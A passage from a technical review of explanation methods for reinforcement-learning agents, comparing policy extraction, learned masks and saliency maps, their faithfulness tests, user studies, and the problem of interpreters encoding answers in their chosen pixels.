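A compromise between the two aims comes from policy extraction, in which researchers copy a trained agent into a simpler policy that is easier to check. The simple policy often can't reproduce every action, so it matters which ones it gets right. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which copies the agent into a decision tree. It gives each state a weight equal to the most return that a wrong action there could cost:

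$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

VIPER builds the tree in rounds:

1. Let the agent play in the first round, and the latest tree in every later one, and record the states they visit.
2. Label each state with the action the agent would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from all the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
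4. Fit a decision tree to this set and start the next round.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. Letting the trees play matters because their mistakes lead to situations the agent would rarely reach, so the data also include the agent's actions for those situations.

A made-up example with two states and two actions shows what the weights do. The agent moves down while the ball is flying away and up when the ball is about to arrive.

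| State | Share of steps | Value of agent's action | Value of other action | Weight | Share of new training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball flying away | 90% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 15% |
| Ball about to arrive | 10% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 85% |

Suppose the tree is so small that it must take the same action everywhere. "Always down" matches the agent's action 90% of the time and loses $0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.05$ per step on average. "Always up" matches only 10% of the time but loses $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$. Plain copying produces "always down", while VIPER produces "always up".

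Bastani and colleagues prove that the two criteria can give almost opposite results. In their example, an agent walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a reward. A slightly smaller reward is at the far right. In a 30-step episode, a copy that always goes left chooses a different action from the agent about 3% of the time, but it misses the turning and earns 0. A copy that always goes right chooses a different action about 97% of the time and earns more than 29 out of a possible 30.

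"Always right" is the better copy for someone who needs a simple policy that performs well. But it would be a terrible explanation, because it predicts the wrong direction at nearly every step. So return weighting can have the same drawback as reward matching when the copy is too simple to match the agent's actions everywhere.

This choice matters less for larger trees. On Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the agent's perfect score of 21, while DAgger, an earlier method that counts all mismatches equally, needed 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459 nodes respectively. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are still larger than necessary for their performance. A person can't easily read a tree of 769 nodes, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a program could verify. In a simplified version of Pong,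 such a program found a case where a 31-node tree could miss the ball. They corrected the tree and proved that it never loses.

They report the trees' scores but not how often the trees choose the same action as the agent. The Pong tree's inputs describe the ball and its own paddle but not the opponent's paddle. If the original agent had relied on the opponent, as Delfosse and colleagues' agents did, the tree could still have scored 21 without revealing this.

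The weights also have limits. They depend on the worst possible action, so an action nearly as good as the agent's is penalized as heavily as the worst one. VIPER would still treat steering by 0.12 instead of 0.15 as a mistake. For agents without action-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability, so the weight measures how strongly the agent prefers some actions to others. Huang and colleagues found such preferences less reliable than action-values for identifying critical states.

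### Combining both aims in one objective

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, put the two aims into a single formula. Their method, EXPLAIN, copies an agent $\pi$ into a linear policy $\pi_\theta$, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the input features. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\Big] - \eta \sum_{s,a} \big(\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)^2$$

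where $A$ is the advantage of an action for the original agent. The first term favours actions that lead to a high return, and the second favours the agent's own action probabilities. Unlike VIPER, EXPLAIN learns from a fixed recording and doesn't have to ask the agent about new states.

The formula comes from an upper limit on how much less return the copy can earn than the agent, but this limit doesn't help choose $\eta$. For a discount factor of 0.99, the limit multiplies its measure of the difference between the policies by about 495,000. Dispoto and colleagues set $\eta$ to values such as 0.01 and 0.001 in their experiments, which put far more emphasis on return.

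Dispoto and colleagues compared the full formula with plain copying on two control tasks. In the first, the agent had to balance a pole by choosing among 100 actions, which they designed so that several had the same effect. The full formula gave a higher average return and less variation between runs, as one would expect when the exact choice of action often doesn't matter. In the second task, a version of Mountain Car with 50 actions, plain copying was sufficient, which they attribute to the small effect of individual errors in that task.

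Dispoto and colleagues also copied an agent that traded a financial asset. The original model's importance scores were spread over most of its input features, but the linear copy reduced to a simple rule of buying when the volume of the best buying offers exceeds that of the best selling offers, and selling when it is smaller. The rule made a profit as long as trades cost nothing. They do not report how often the original agent made the same trades, so the rule may be a better description of how to trade well on these data than of how the agent trades.

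The first term of the formula makes this more likely, because the copy gains whenever it chooses a better action than the agent would. If the agent regularly makes a mistake, the copy may correct it, and someone reading the copy would never find out that the agent makes it. RL-in-RL avoids this by penalising a higher reward as much as a lower one.

### Choosing between them

Yang and colleagues accept that features found by action matching help people predict what an agent will do next. They call the features found by reward matching a "safety boundary", meaning the features that guarantee the agent's expected performance. An explanation for a passenger who wants to know how sharply the car will turn therefore needs to include the yellow line. A road authority deciding which lines to keep repainted needs the right white line, but it should also test what happens when several lines fade at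 once.

Action matching is the safer choice for someone who suspects that an agent has learned the wrong goal, because it doesn't rely on the stated reward. Making both masks would be even more informative. A feature that appears only in the action-matching mask may be harmless, like the yellow line, or it may be something the agent pursues for no reward, like the useless keys. An experimenter can tell which by moving the feature and watching whether the agent follows it or only adjusts its steering.

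## How learned explanations compare with saliency maps in tests

The dispute over actions and rewards matters only to someone who has decided to train an interpreter. A saliency map needs no training, so a learned explanation is worth the extra work only if it has some advantage. It could give a sharper picture, agree better with the agent's behaviour, take less computation per explanation or be more useful to its readers.

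Sharpness is hard to measure, though easy to see. Yang and colleagues compared the masks of RL-in-RL and SSINet with blur maps and gradient maps on Atari games and found the learned masks "more precise", but they judged this by eye from example frames. Beylier and colleagues point out that researchers usually make saliency maps for one agent in a few situations and then interpret them by inspection.

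The learned masks look tidier, but that is partly because their training penalises large masks. Yang and colleagues also write that blur and gradient maps can't show relative importance. Both methods give a number to each pixel they test, so whether the maps show relative importance depends on how they are drawn.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* gives a typical example from Super Mario Bros., in which Mario moves left near two pipes with biting plants on top. VisionMask highlights the two plants, while the blur map highlights almost the entire frame. The paper calls VisionMask's picture accurate because avoiding the plants is a sensible reason to move left, but an agent can move left for a reason that no person would think of. An edited frame provides better evidence. When the researchers removed the plants, the agent jumped to the right instead.

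### Playing with only the highlighted pixels

To test an explanation without judging it by eye, researchers can hide everything it doesn't highlight and let the agent play. If the visible pixels contain what the agent needs, it should score about as well as usual. Yang and colleagues ran this test in three Atari games. The table shows average returns over five random seeds.

| Game | Reward matching (RL-in-RL) | Action matching (SSINet) | Blurring patches | Gradients |
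|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

With blur maps, the agents earned 62% to 76% of what they earned with RL-in-RL's masks, and with gradient maps, 29% to 40%. Results with RL-in-RL's masks and action matching's masks were within 2% of each other in Enduro and Space Invaders. RL-in-RL was 9% ahead in Seaquest, but there are no figures for the variation between seeds, so the difference could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues call the two methods comparable and write that they are not trying to "beat" action matching.

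The table omits the agent's return with nothing hidden, so readers can't tell how much each mask lowers it. It also omits how much of the screen each method left visible, which matters because a method can do well on this test by showing more. A random mask of the same size as each method's would have been a useful control.

An error in one frame can also affect the rest of the game. If a map hides an oncoming car in one frame out of 50, the agent may crash and lose the rest of its reward, even though the other 49 maps were good. The test therefore measures whether the agent can play safely with a whole set of masks, which is stricter than checking whether a typical mask shows the right things.

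### Adding and removing pixels

The *insertion test* and the *deletion test* check single frames. Both rank the pixels from most to least important according to the explanation.

1. The insertion test starts with an empty frame and restores the original pixels in that order. After each one, the tester records the probability that the agent gives to its original action.
2. The deletion test starts with the full frame and removes pixels in the same order, again recording the probability.
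3. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which amounts to the average probability.

A good ranking has a high insertion score, because adding a few pixels restores the action, and a low deletion score, because removing a few makes the action disappear.

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask, trained with a slightly different loss from the one described earlier, with four attribution methods on public PPO agents. The four were SARFA, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, LIME and RISE. LIME hides combinations of small regions and fits a simple linear model to the agent's responses. RISE applies many random masks and gives pixels credit when the action's score stays high. Each cell shows the insertion score followed by the deletion score for the first 25% of pixels, with the best scores in bold.

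| Game | VisionMask | LIME | RISE | Greydanus and colleagues | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | **0.42** / **0.20** | 0.23 / 0.34 | 0.29 / 0.28 | 0.20 / 0.57 | 0.21 / 0.56 |
| Enduro | **0.40** / 0.37 | 0.36 / 0.38 | 0.36 / 0.41 | 0.33 / 0.38 | 0.33 / **0.35** |
| Seaquest | **0.33** / **0.07** | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.12 | 0.07 / 0.29 | 0.08 / 0.11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | **0.64** / **0.23** | 0.19 / 0.48 | 0.23 / 0.43 | 0.13 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.35 |

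VisionMask has the best insertion score in every game. SARFA has a better deletion score than VisionMask in Enduro, and a slightly better one in Ms. Pac-Man when the deletion test continues through all the pixels (0.188 against 0.196), although the paper states that VisionMask outperforms all the other methods in all environments.

The Enduro scores are close together because the agent's preference for its original action hardly depends on how much of the frame it sees. The agent gave that action an average probability of 0.33 to 0.40 with at most a quarter of the pixels visible, and 0.35 to 0.41 with at least three quarters visible. The test therefore can't separate good rankings from bad ones very well for this agent.

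Zuo and colleagues also multiplied each frame by its whole map and checked whether the agent still chose the same action. The table gives the share of frames in which it did. The number in brackets is the F1 score, averaged over the possible actions so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Game | VisionMask | LIME | RISE | Greydanus and colleagues | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 91% (0.70) | 79% (0.23) | 81% (0.30) | 17% (0.28) | 17% (0.28) |
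| Enduro | 91% (0.51) | 88% (0.38) | 90% (0.47) | 27% (0.13) | 28% (0.14) |
| Seaquest | 95% (0.47) | 91% (0.21) | 92% (0.27) | 45% (0.16) | 45% (0.17) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98% (0.77) | 85% (0.16) | 93% (0.51) | 46% (0.33) | 42% (0.31) |

The percentages alone can mislead. LIME's masks preserved the action in 85% of Ms. Pac-Man frames, but the F1 score of 0.16 suggests that they mostly preserved one or two common actions. A blank frame might preserve this agent's action nearly as often, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

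Zuo and colleagues suggest that the last two methods did badly because their maps included almost all the pixels. But if the maps showed those pixels at full strength, the agent would see almost the whole frame and nearly always take the same action as it does on the full frame. A more likely reason is that the maps contain small numbers. If a plant has a saliency of 0.1, multiplying the frame by the map leaves the plant at a tenth of its strength, blended into the background. Rescaling the maps could therefore change these percentages a lot. It would not change the insertion and deletion scores, which depend only on the order of the pixels, and both methods usually did worse than VisionMask on those scores too.

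### Why the tests favour learned masks

Letting the agent play with masked frames tests almost exactly what SSINet trains its masks to do. The learned masks succeed on new frames, which shows that they generalise. The calculation of a blur map doesn't ensure that the highlighted patches are enough for the agent to play with. Saliency maps make poor masks in this test, but they may still correctly measure what they were designed to measure.

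VisionMask also benefits from the choice of filler for hidden pixels. Zuo and colleagues chose a background for each game after black and blurred fillers did not produce clear masks. They used the same backgrounds in their insertion and deletion tests, so VisionMask had already adapted to the test's filler during training, while the blur method, for example, had made its maps with a different one.

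A test can also favour saliency maps. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares LIME, RISE and a method that covers patches of the frame. It leaves out the deletion test because removing pixels is too similar to how these methods make their maps.

Some recent interpreters are trained on the same measures used to test them. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) collects explanations from existing methods, keeps those that score well on ten measures of faithfulness, and trains a network on them with an additional loss derived from the measures. The network then gets the highest overall score on the same ten measures. This shows that a network can learn to score well on them, but showing that its explanations are better would require a test that was not used in training.

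The choice of filler can matter more than the choice of method. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests on a network that classifies breast scans. When they used black as the filler for deleted patches, a random ranking scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346, so the test barely separated good explanations from random ones. When they instead made the network ignore the patches, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the best methods 0.336. They think the black patches made the images so unnatural that the network's confidence fell regardless of what was covered. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also finds that rankings of attribution methods depend heavily on the filler, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of filler for this reason.

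A single score can also hide where a method does well. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares learned masks with a patch-covering method on an image classifier. The learned masks had the better total area under the curve on both tests. But the patch method's curves were steeper at first, so it was better at picking out the few most important pixels. A reader who only looks at the brightest part of a map might prefer the patch method.

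### Different masks with the same score

Insertion and deletion scores also ignore how much a mask shows. Suppose the Pong frame from the first section consists of four patches of equal size. Two masks give them these invented values:

| Mask | Ball | Own paddle | Opponent's paddle | Scoreboard | Average value | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
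| Wide | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.37 |

Both masks rank the patches in the same order. Restoring the patches one at a time raises the probability of "up" to 0.70, 0.87, 0.89 and 0.90, which average 0.84. Removing them in the same order lowers it to 0.42, 0.36, 0.35 and 0.35, which average 0.37. The two masks therefore get the same scores, although a reader of the wide mask would conclude that the scoreboard matters nearly as much as the ball.

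Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, found a similar case with a picture of handwritten digits. One mask showed about 25% of the image and another about 89%, yet their insertion scores were 0.981 and 0.986, and their deletion scores were also close. Singh and colleagues propose a measure that subtracts the share of the image a mask shows, which gave the smaller mask 0.617 and the larger one −0.019. But the result depends on the threshold above which a pixel counts as shown, and they recommend choosing the threshold that gives the highest score. They also train their own interpreter on an approximation of this measure.

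The deletion test has the opposite problem when an agent has another cue it can use. If a car can steer by either of two road lines, a mask that shows only one line gets a poor deletion score, because the car can still steer by the other after the first is deleted. Singh and colleagues give a similar example, in which a mask and its complement both lead to the right answer.

A plainly wrong explanation can score highly. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately incorrect map, Fake-CAM, that outperformed leading methods on existing measures. It also reports that insertion, deletion and two related tests often rank the same methods differently. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion score shows only that the inserted pixels are enough to produce the output along the particular series of altered images used in the test.

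A fairer comparison would keep the same share of highest-ranked pixels from every map, replace the rest in a way that no method had trained with, and include random rankings. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zuo and colleagues did all of this. The results still favour learned masks for finding a small part of the frame that is enough for the agent to act on, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

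### The cost of an explanation

A trained interpreter is very fast. Zuo and colleagues measured the time three methods took to explain their test frames on the same kind of processor:

| Game | Frames | VisionMask | RISE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 970 | 10 seconds | 52 minutes | 25 hours 45 minutes |
| Enduro | 4,000 | 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Seaquest | 4,000 | 12 seconds | 11 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes |
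| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,000 | 10 seconds | 9 minutes | 3 hours 2 minutes |

These times leave out VisionMask's training. If training takes $T$ seconds, and a map takes $c$ seconds with a saliency method and $c'$ with the interpreter, the interpreter saves time overall after $T/(c-c')$ frames. If training took an hour, the interpreter would take less total time than RISE after about 1,100 frames in Super Mario Bros. and about 30,000 in Enduro.

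Another estimate comes from counting how many times each method runs the agent. For Enduro, VisionMask trained on about 8,000 frames 36 times and ran the agent on two masked versions of each frame every time, for a total of about 576,000 runs. The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues needs 256 runs per map, so the same number of runs would produce about 2,250 maps. Training VisionMask also involves backward passes and a large network of its own, so this count understates the computation it requires.

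Training an interpreter therefore makes sense for someone who wants a mask for every frame of many games, or masks that appear while the agent is playing. Explaining a few odd decisions takes less computation with saliency maps. Gradient maps take little computation in both cases, but Zuo and colleagues did not include them in the comparison. Developers would also have to train a new interpreter for every new agent, and again each time they retrain an agent.

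RL-in-RL also requires a simulator that can return to the same state. StateMask can take a long time to train. Once trained, it scores an episode about as quickly as a method that reads the agent's value estimates, according to *StateMask*. Computing the lazy gap took much longer in the games where the researchers timed it, because the agents there did not supply action-values and the researchers had to estimate them.

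*Learn to Rank* (2026) combines training with adjustment for each image. It trains a network to rank the parts of a picture for an image classifier. Without adjustment, the network's maps compete with, and sometimes beat, those from methods that optimise a new map for each image. Three steps of adjustment per image improve the network's maps further.

### What people learn from the explanations

An accurate mask that takes little compute may still not help people. *StateMask* reports a survey of a convenience sample of 41 people. About 29% were experts in explainable reinforcement learning or had published in the field, and 20% had never heard of it. They watched videos of a simulated robot taking penalty kicks, with the critical steps marked by StateMask, EDGE, the lazy gap or the state's value, and chose the explanation that "best matched their intuition". Of the participants, 71% chose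 StateMask for a strong agent and 59% chose it for a weaker one.

The StateMask paper concludes that its method helps people understand an agent's policy better, but its survey asked people for a preference and didn't test their understanding. The survey also compared StateMask only with other methods that rank moments, so it gives no evidence about saliency maps.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested what 133 people learned about three Ms. Pac-Man agents from short clips of their play. One agent was trained on the normal score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. Some people saw clips from randomly chosen moments, while others saw important moments, where the agent's best action had a much higher value than its second-best, with near-duplicates removed. Half of each group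 also saw saliency maps, made by layer-wise relevance propagation, on top of the clips.

The participants had to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing them for wrong ones. They also had to say which of two agents played better.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Average score for picking objects | Chose the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
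| Random moments | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

People were clearly better at picking the right objects when they were shown important moments, with or without saliency maps. Seeing important moments also helped them choose the better agent when there were no maps. Adding maps did not statistically significantly improve performance on either task. Among people shown random clips, those who also saw maps picked objects less well on average, but the researchers tested only for improvements, so they did not check whether this was a real effect.

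The maps may have helped in a way that the scores mostly didn't measure. In their written descriptions, participants who saw maps were more likely to note that the agents mainly used the area around Pac-Man, while those who saw important moments were more likely to name the agents' goals. Participants earned points for knowing the goals, and Huber and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not look directly at the object it is after. Among participants who saw important moments, the average score for the written descriptions was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, a difference that could still be due to chance (p = 0.088).

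People also had trouble reading the maps. Fewer than a third of their justifications in the object task mentioned the highlighting. In pilot tests, some thought an agent with widely spread attention was good because it seemed to be considering more information, but it had not yet learned what was important. Participants who had studied AI did better with maps at choosing between agents, but only 17 of them did that task. Learned masks might be easier to read because they show less.

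The researchers in this study used the agents' own action-values to find the important moments, so neither kind of explanation came from a second learner. The results suggest that choosing good moments helps people more than highlighting pixels, but they don't show whether a learned mask is more useful than a saliency map. A direct test could adapt Zhang and colleagues' study of written explanations, in which each participant predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 to 18 times as high with explanations based on a decision tree as with no explanation or with two simpler kinds. Replacing the written explanations with learned masks and saliency maps of the same agent would show which helps people more.

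## Does a learned explanation describe the agent or the interpreter?

An interpreter that learns to preserve actions can score well without showing what the agent uses in normal play. The interpreter receives the whole frame, so it can work out the right action itself and signal it to the agent through the pixels it chooses. The agent's response to a mostly black frame may also be largely unrelated to its response to an ordinary one.

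### Passing on the answer through the choice of pixels

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call the first problem *encoding*. One of their examples is L2X, which trains two networks together. A selector takes a whole image and picks a few pixels, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels alone. On handwritten digits, the predictor was right 96.0% of the time from a single pixel. One pixel's value can't identify a digit that reliably. The selector had classified the digit and picked a pixel whose position encoded it, and the predictor had learned which position meant which digit.

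To expose the code, Jethani and colleagues trained another network, EVAL-X, on images with randomly hidden pixels, so it had no code to learn. Given only the single pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X classified 11.4% of the digits correctly, barely better than guessing.

A single feature is also provably enough for a perfect code if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels. Such a code is the best possible solution if the objective penalises showing more features. A poorly trained selector may fail to find it, so better training can produce a worse explanation.

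SSINet, RL-in-RL and VisionMask replace L2X's predictor with a frozen agent, which can't learn a code. But the interpreter can learn how the agent happens to respond to particular pixels. Suppose a Pong agent sees a frame that is black except for one background pixel. It moves up if that pixel is in the top left corner, moves down if it is in the top right, and stays put if it is in the bottom left. Nobody designed these responses, and they make no difference in normal play, where the background always looks the same. The table compares two invented masks for this agent.

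| Where the ball is heading | Agent's action | Ball and paddle visible (60 pixels) | One background pixel visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the paddle | Up | Up | Top left corner: up |
| Below the paddle | Down | Down | Top right corner: down |
| Straight at the paddle | Stay | Stay | Bottom left corner: stay |

Both masks preserve every action, but the second shows a sixtieth as many pixels, so it scores better at any positive $\alpha$. A reader would conclude that the agent steers by the corners of the screen. SSINet's decoder could easily compute which corner to show, because it receives the same features the agent uses to calculate its action. Reward matching allows even more codes of this kind, since the masked agent only has to earn the same reward.

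Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, describe the same trick for EVAL-X, which is also frozen when it judges an explanation. Anyone with access to EVAL-X can search a text for a single word that makes it output the desired label. Without access, it is also possible to train four approximate copies of EVAL-X and choose words by majority vote. Given only one word chosen this way from each film review, EVAL-X correctly classified 84% of the reviews as positive or negative.

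Interpreters of game-playing agents may not do this in practice. The masks that Shi and colleagues show follow road lines, players and balls, unlike a one-pixel code. Dabkowski and Gal also found that a network trained on many images rarely exploits a classifier's quirks. A partial code would be harder to notice, for example if the interpreter made a real road line brighter or dimmer to correct the agent's steering.

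### Hiding the feature that decides what matters

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. Let $y$ be the label, or for an agent its action, and let $x_v = a$ mean that the features in the set $v$ have the values $a$. Let $E_v = 1$ mean that the interpreter chose to show exactly that set. An explanation encodes if, for some of the sets it shows,

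$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

where $q$ is a probability. In other words, the interpreter's choice of features reveals something about the action that the features themselves do not. The corner pixels in Pong are an extreme case, because their brightness never changes and all the information is in the choice.

Jethani and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which one feature decides which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, means that a heart scan will best predict the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can show the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without showing the troponin level that determined the choice.

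Puli and colleagues analyse a simple example with three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. When $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and when $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. Suppose an interpreter shows $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second. The feature it shows matches the label 90% of the time, although $a$ by itself matches the label only $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 70\%$ of the time. The difference comes from $c$, which the interpreter uses to choose the feature but never shows to the reader.

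Several tests miss this. ROAR and FRESH remove the visible feature and check whether the remaining ones still predict the label. The explanation passes because $b$ and $c$ contain no information about the label when it depends on $a$. With no limit on the explanation's size, EVAL-X would give a higher score for showing $c$ as well. But if the interpreter may show only one feature, EVAL-X scores this explanation higher than one that always shows $c$, because $c$ alone predicts nothing.

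Puli and colleagues propose another score, STRIPE-X, which ranks every explanation without encoding above every explanation with it. The drawback is that an explanation that always shows the useless feature $c$ ranks above the one that shows $a$ or $b$, because only the second one encodes.

### Frames unlike any the agent has seen

A mask's score depends on how the agent behaves in masked frames, but users want to know how it behaves in ordinary ones. An experiment by Hsia and colleagues shows how different behavior on masked and ordinary inputs can be. They added a second network to a text classifier to detect whether a text was complete, contained only the words an explanation had highlighted, or contained only the remaining words. The combined system classified complete texts as before, but for the other two kinds it output whatever confidence would give the explanation the best score.

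This left the classifier's predictions on complete film reviews unchanged. But removing words highlighted at random now lowered its measured confidence by 0.65, up from 0.01. Removing the words LIME highlighted for the unmodified classifier lowered confidence by only 0.38. Similarly, two agents could play identically in every ordinary frame and still get different masks from the same interpreter. Nobody is likely to build such a pair on purpose, but ordinary training doesn't determine how an agent responds to a mostly black frame.

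Black can also have a meaning in the game. In Tennis, an important feature was black, so multiplying it by zero did not change it. The mask could mark the feature as hidden while the agent still saw it. Similarly, if an empty oxygen gauge in Seaquest looks black, the interpreter can mark the gauge as hidden whenever the tank is empty without changing the frame. The mask would then leave out the gauge when the empty gauge is the reason the submarine surfaces.

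*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) analyses this kind of leak in systems that train a selector and a predictor together. In one example, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. If the program replaces hidden values with 0, the selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that 0 means "warm". The temperature then looks unimportant on those days, although it determines whether the shop sells ice cream. Replacing hidden values with the average has the same weakness.

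Their solution is to replace hidden values with random ones from the data:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1-m_j)\,\hat{x}_j$$

where $x_j$ is the real value of feature $j$, $m_j$ its mask value and $\hat{x}_j$ the random replacement. For masks that show or hide each feature completely, no information can leak if the replacements come from cases that match the visible features. Such cases are hard to find or model, so Ellinson and colleagues draw each feature's replacement separately. Their predictor trains on these mixtures and gets used to them. A frozen game-playing agent would not, and a frame with every hidden pixel taken from a different moment of play would look like noise to it.

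A frozen agent therefore needs whole, realistic frames that agree with the visible pixels, which is how Beechey and colleagues define their Shapley values. In the Pong example, every frame agrees with a visible background pixel, so the program would fill in the rest from random moments of play. If the agent moves up in 40% of frames, moves down in 40% and stays put in 20%, the one-pixel masks would preserve its action only $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.2^2 = 36\%$ of the time, instead of always. Masks that show the ball and the paddle would still score well. Realistic frames don't solve the problem of the hidden feature $c$, though, because EVAL-X already evaluates the visible values in this way.

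More natural fillers also seem to make tests more informative. In breast-scan tests by Poolpol and colleagues, the gap between the best method and a random ranking was 0.009 with black patches and 0.153 when they used the darkest value in each image instead. Making the network ignore the patches worked best, but this requires a transformer, a type of network that can leave patches out of its calculations. The convolutional networks that play Atari games in most of these studies need a value for every pixel.

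### Why masked agents drove better

Shi and colleagues compared their Duckietown agent's return with and without SSINet's masks on ten maps, averaging over 15 episodes on each. The agent got a higher return with the masks on every map except a city map with S-shaped bends. Shi and colleagues conclude that the masks keep the information the agent needs and filter out the rest.

The masks may have helped by removing distractions. The city maps had trees, buses and houses that the agent had never seen in training, and these could have disturbed its steering. In Shi and colleagues' other experiment, the agent drove best with masks that showed the road lines and little else, which is consistent with this. But the masked agent also did better on its training map, where the background was familiar.

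The other reading is that the interpreter helped to steer. A decoder that changes the agent's input forms a new policy with the agent, which may drive better than the original. SSINet's loss contains no reward, so training did not directly encourage better driving. However, the decoder learned to reproduce the agent's actions in recorded play, and if the recordings came from the training map, those actions were mostly good. On an unfamiliar road, its masks might make the agent act as it would have on the training map. Dimming the frame could also have made the steering gentler, which might incidentally improve the return.

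Under either reading, the higher return counts against the masks as explanations. They were meant to preserve the agent's actions, and a mask that did so perfectly would leave the return unchanged apart from chance. If a parked bus makes the original agent swerve, a faithful mask has to show the bus. A mask that hides the bus makes the agent drive better but can't explain why it originally swerved.

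A test without the interpreter could distinguish the two readings. The simulator contains the positions of the road lines, so researchers could black out everything else and let the agent drive. If the agent's return rose as much as with SSINet's masks, removing distractions would be enough to explain the gain. If it rose less, the decoder must have contributed something else. It would also help to know how often the masked agent chose nearly the same action as the original on each map.

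### Checking the interpreter

Planting a feature is the most direct check, because the researcher knows that the agent depends on it. Greydanus and colleagues tested saliency maps this way by training agents to follow hint pixels. Researchers could test a learned mask on the same agents, and it should show only the hint pixels. Training an agent without a feature, as Yang and colleagues did with the yellow line, is a weaker check because the agent may still respond to the feature when it appears.

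A harder version plants a feature that determines which others matter. Jethani and colleagues built three artificial datasets in which the sign of one number determined which of two formulas produced the label, so that number was important in every case. The methods that train a selector and predictor together, including L2X, selected it only 24% to 62% of the time, while Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, selected it every time.

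REAL-X trains its predictor only on randomly hidden inputs, so the predictor can't learn the selector's code. On handwritten digits, EVAL-X identified 86.7% correctly from the pixels REAL-X selected. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and the next best method 2.29. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent would be to train a copy of the agent on randomly masked frames and use the copy to judge the masks. Hsia and colleagues object to tests based on retrained models because the retrained model is not the one that needs explaining.

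Retraining causes another problem if the new model learns from the interpreter's own masks. Jethani and colleagues and *Don't be fooled* (2023) both point out that the new model can then learn the code in the masks. This affects one of the comparisons in the previous section. The Atari returns that Yang and colleagues list for action matching, blurring and gradients are the same as those in Shi and colleagues' earlier paper, which describes them as the returns of policies trained on only the masked pixels. If so, the returns show that a new policy can learn to play from SSINet's masks, perhaps partly from their shapes, but not that the original agent used those pixels.

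Necessity checks, such as the term VisionMask applies to the hidden remainder, would detect the one-pixel code in Pong, because the ball would still be visible in the remainder and the agent would still react to it. These checks would miss a code like the one that hides $c$, which passes ROAR and FRESH.

Another check is to explain an untrained agent. Jethani and colleagues mention earlier research in which saliency maps looked acceptable even for networks with random parameters. Researchers could test SSINet similarly by training its decoder for an untrained Pong agent. If the masks still outlined the ball and paddles, similar outlines for a trained agent would be weak evidence that it had learned to use them.

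### Testing on systems with known workings

These checks are all indirect. The differentiable Atari console built by Maier and colleagues allows direct checks because its workings are fully known. Jonas and Kording did something similar in neuroscience in 2017, when they applied standard methods for studying brains to a simulation of the microprocessor on which the Atari's processor is based. They found patterns that looked meaningful, but the methods did not reveal how the chip was organised.

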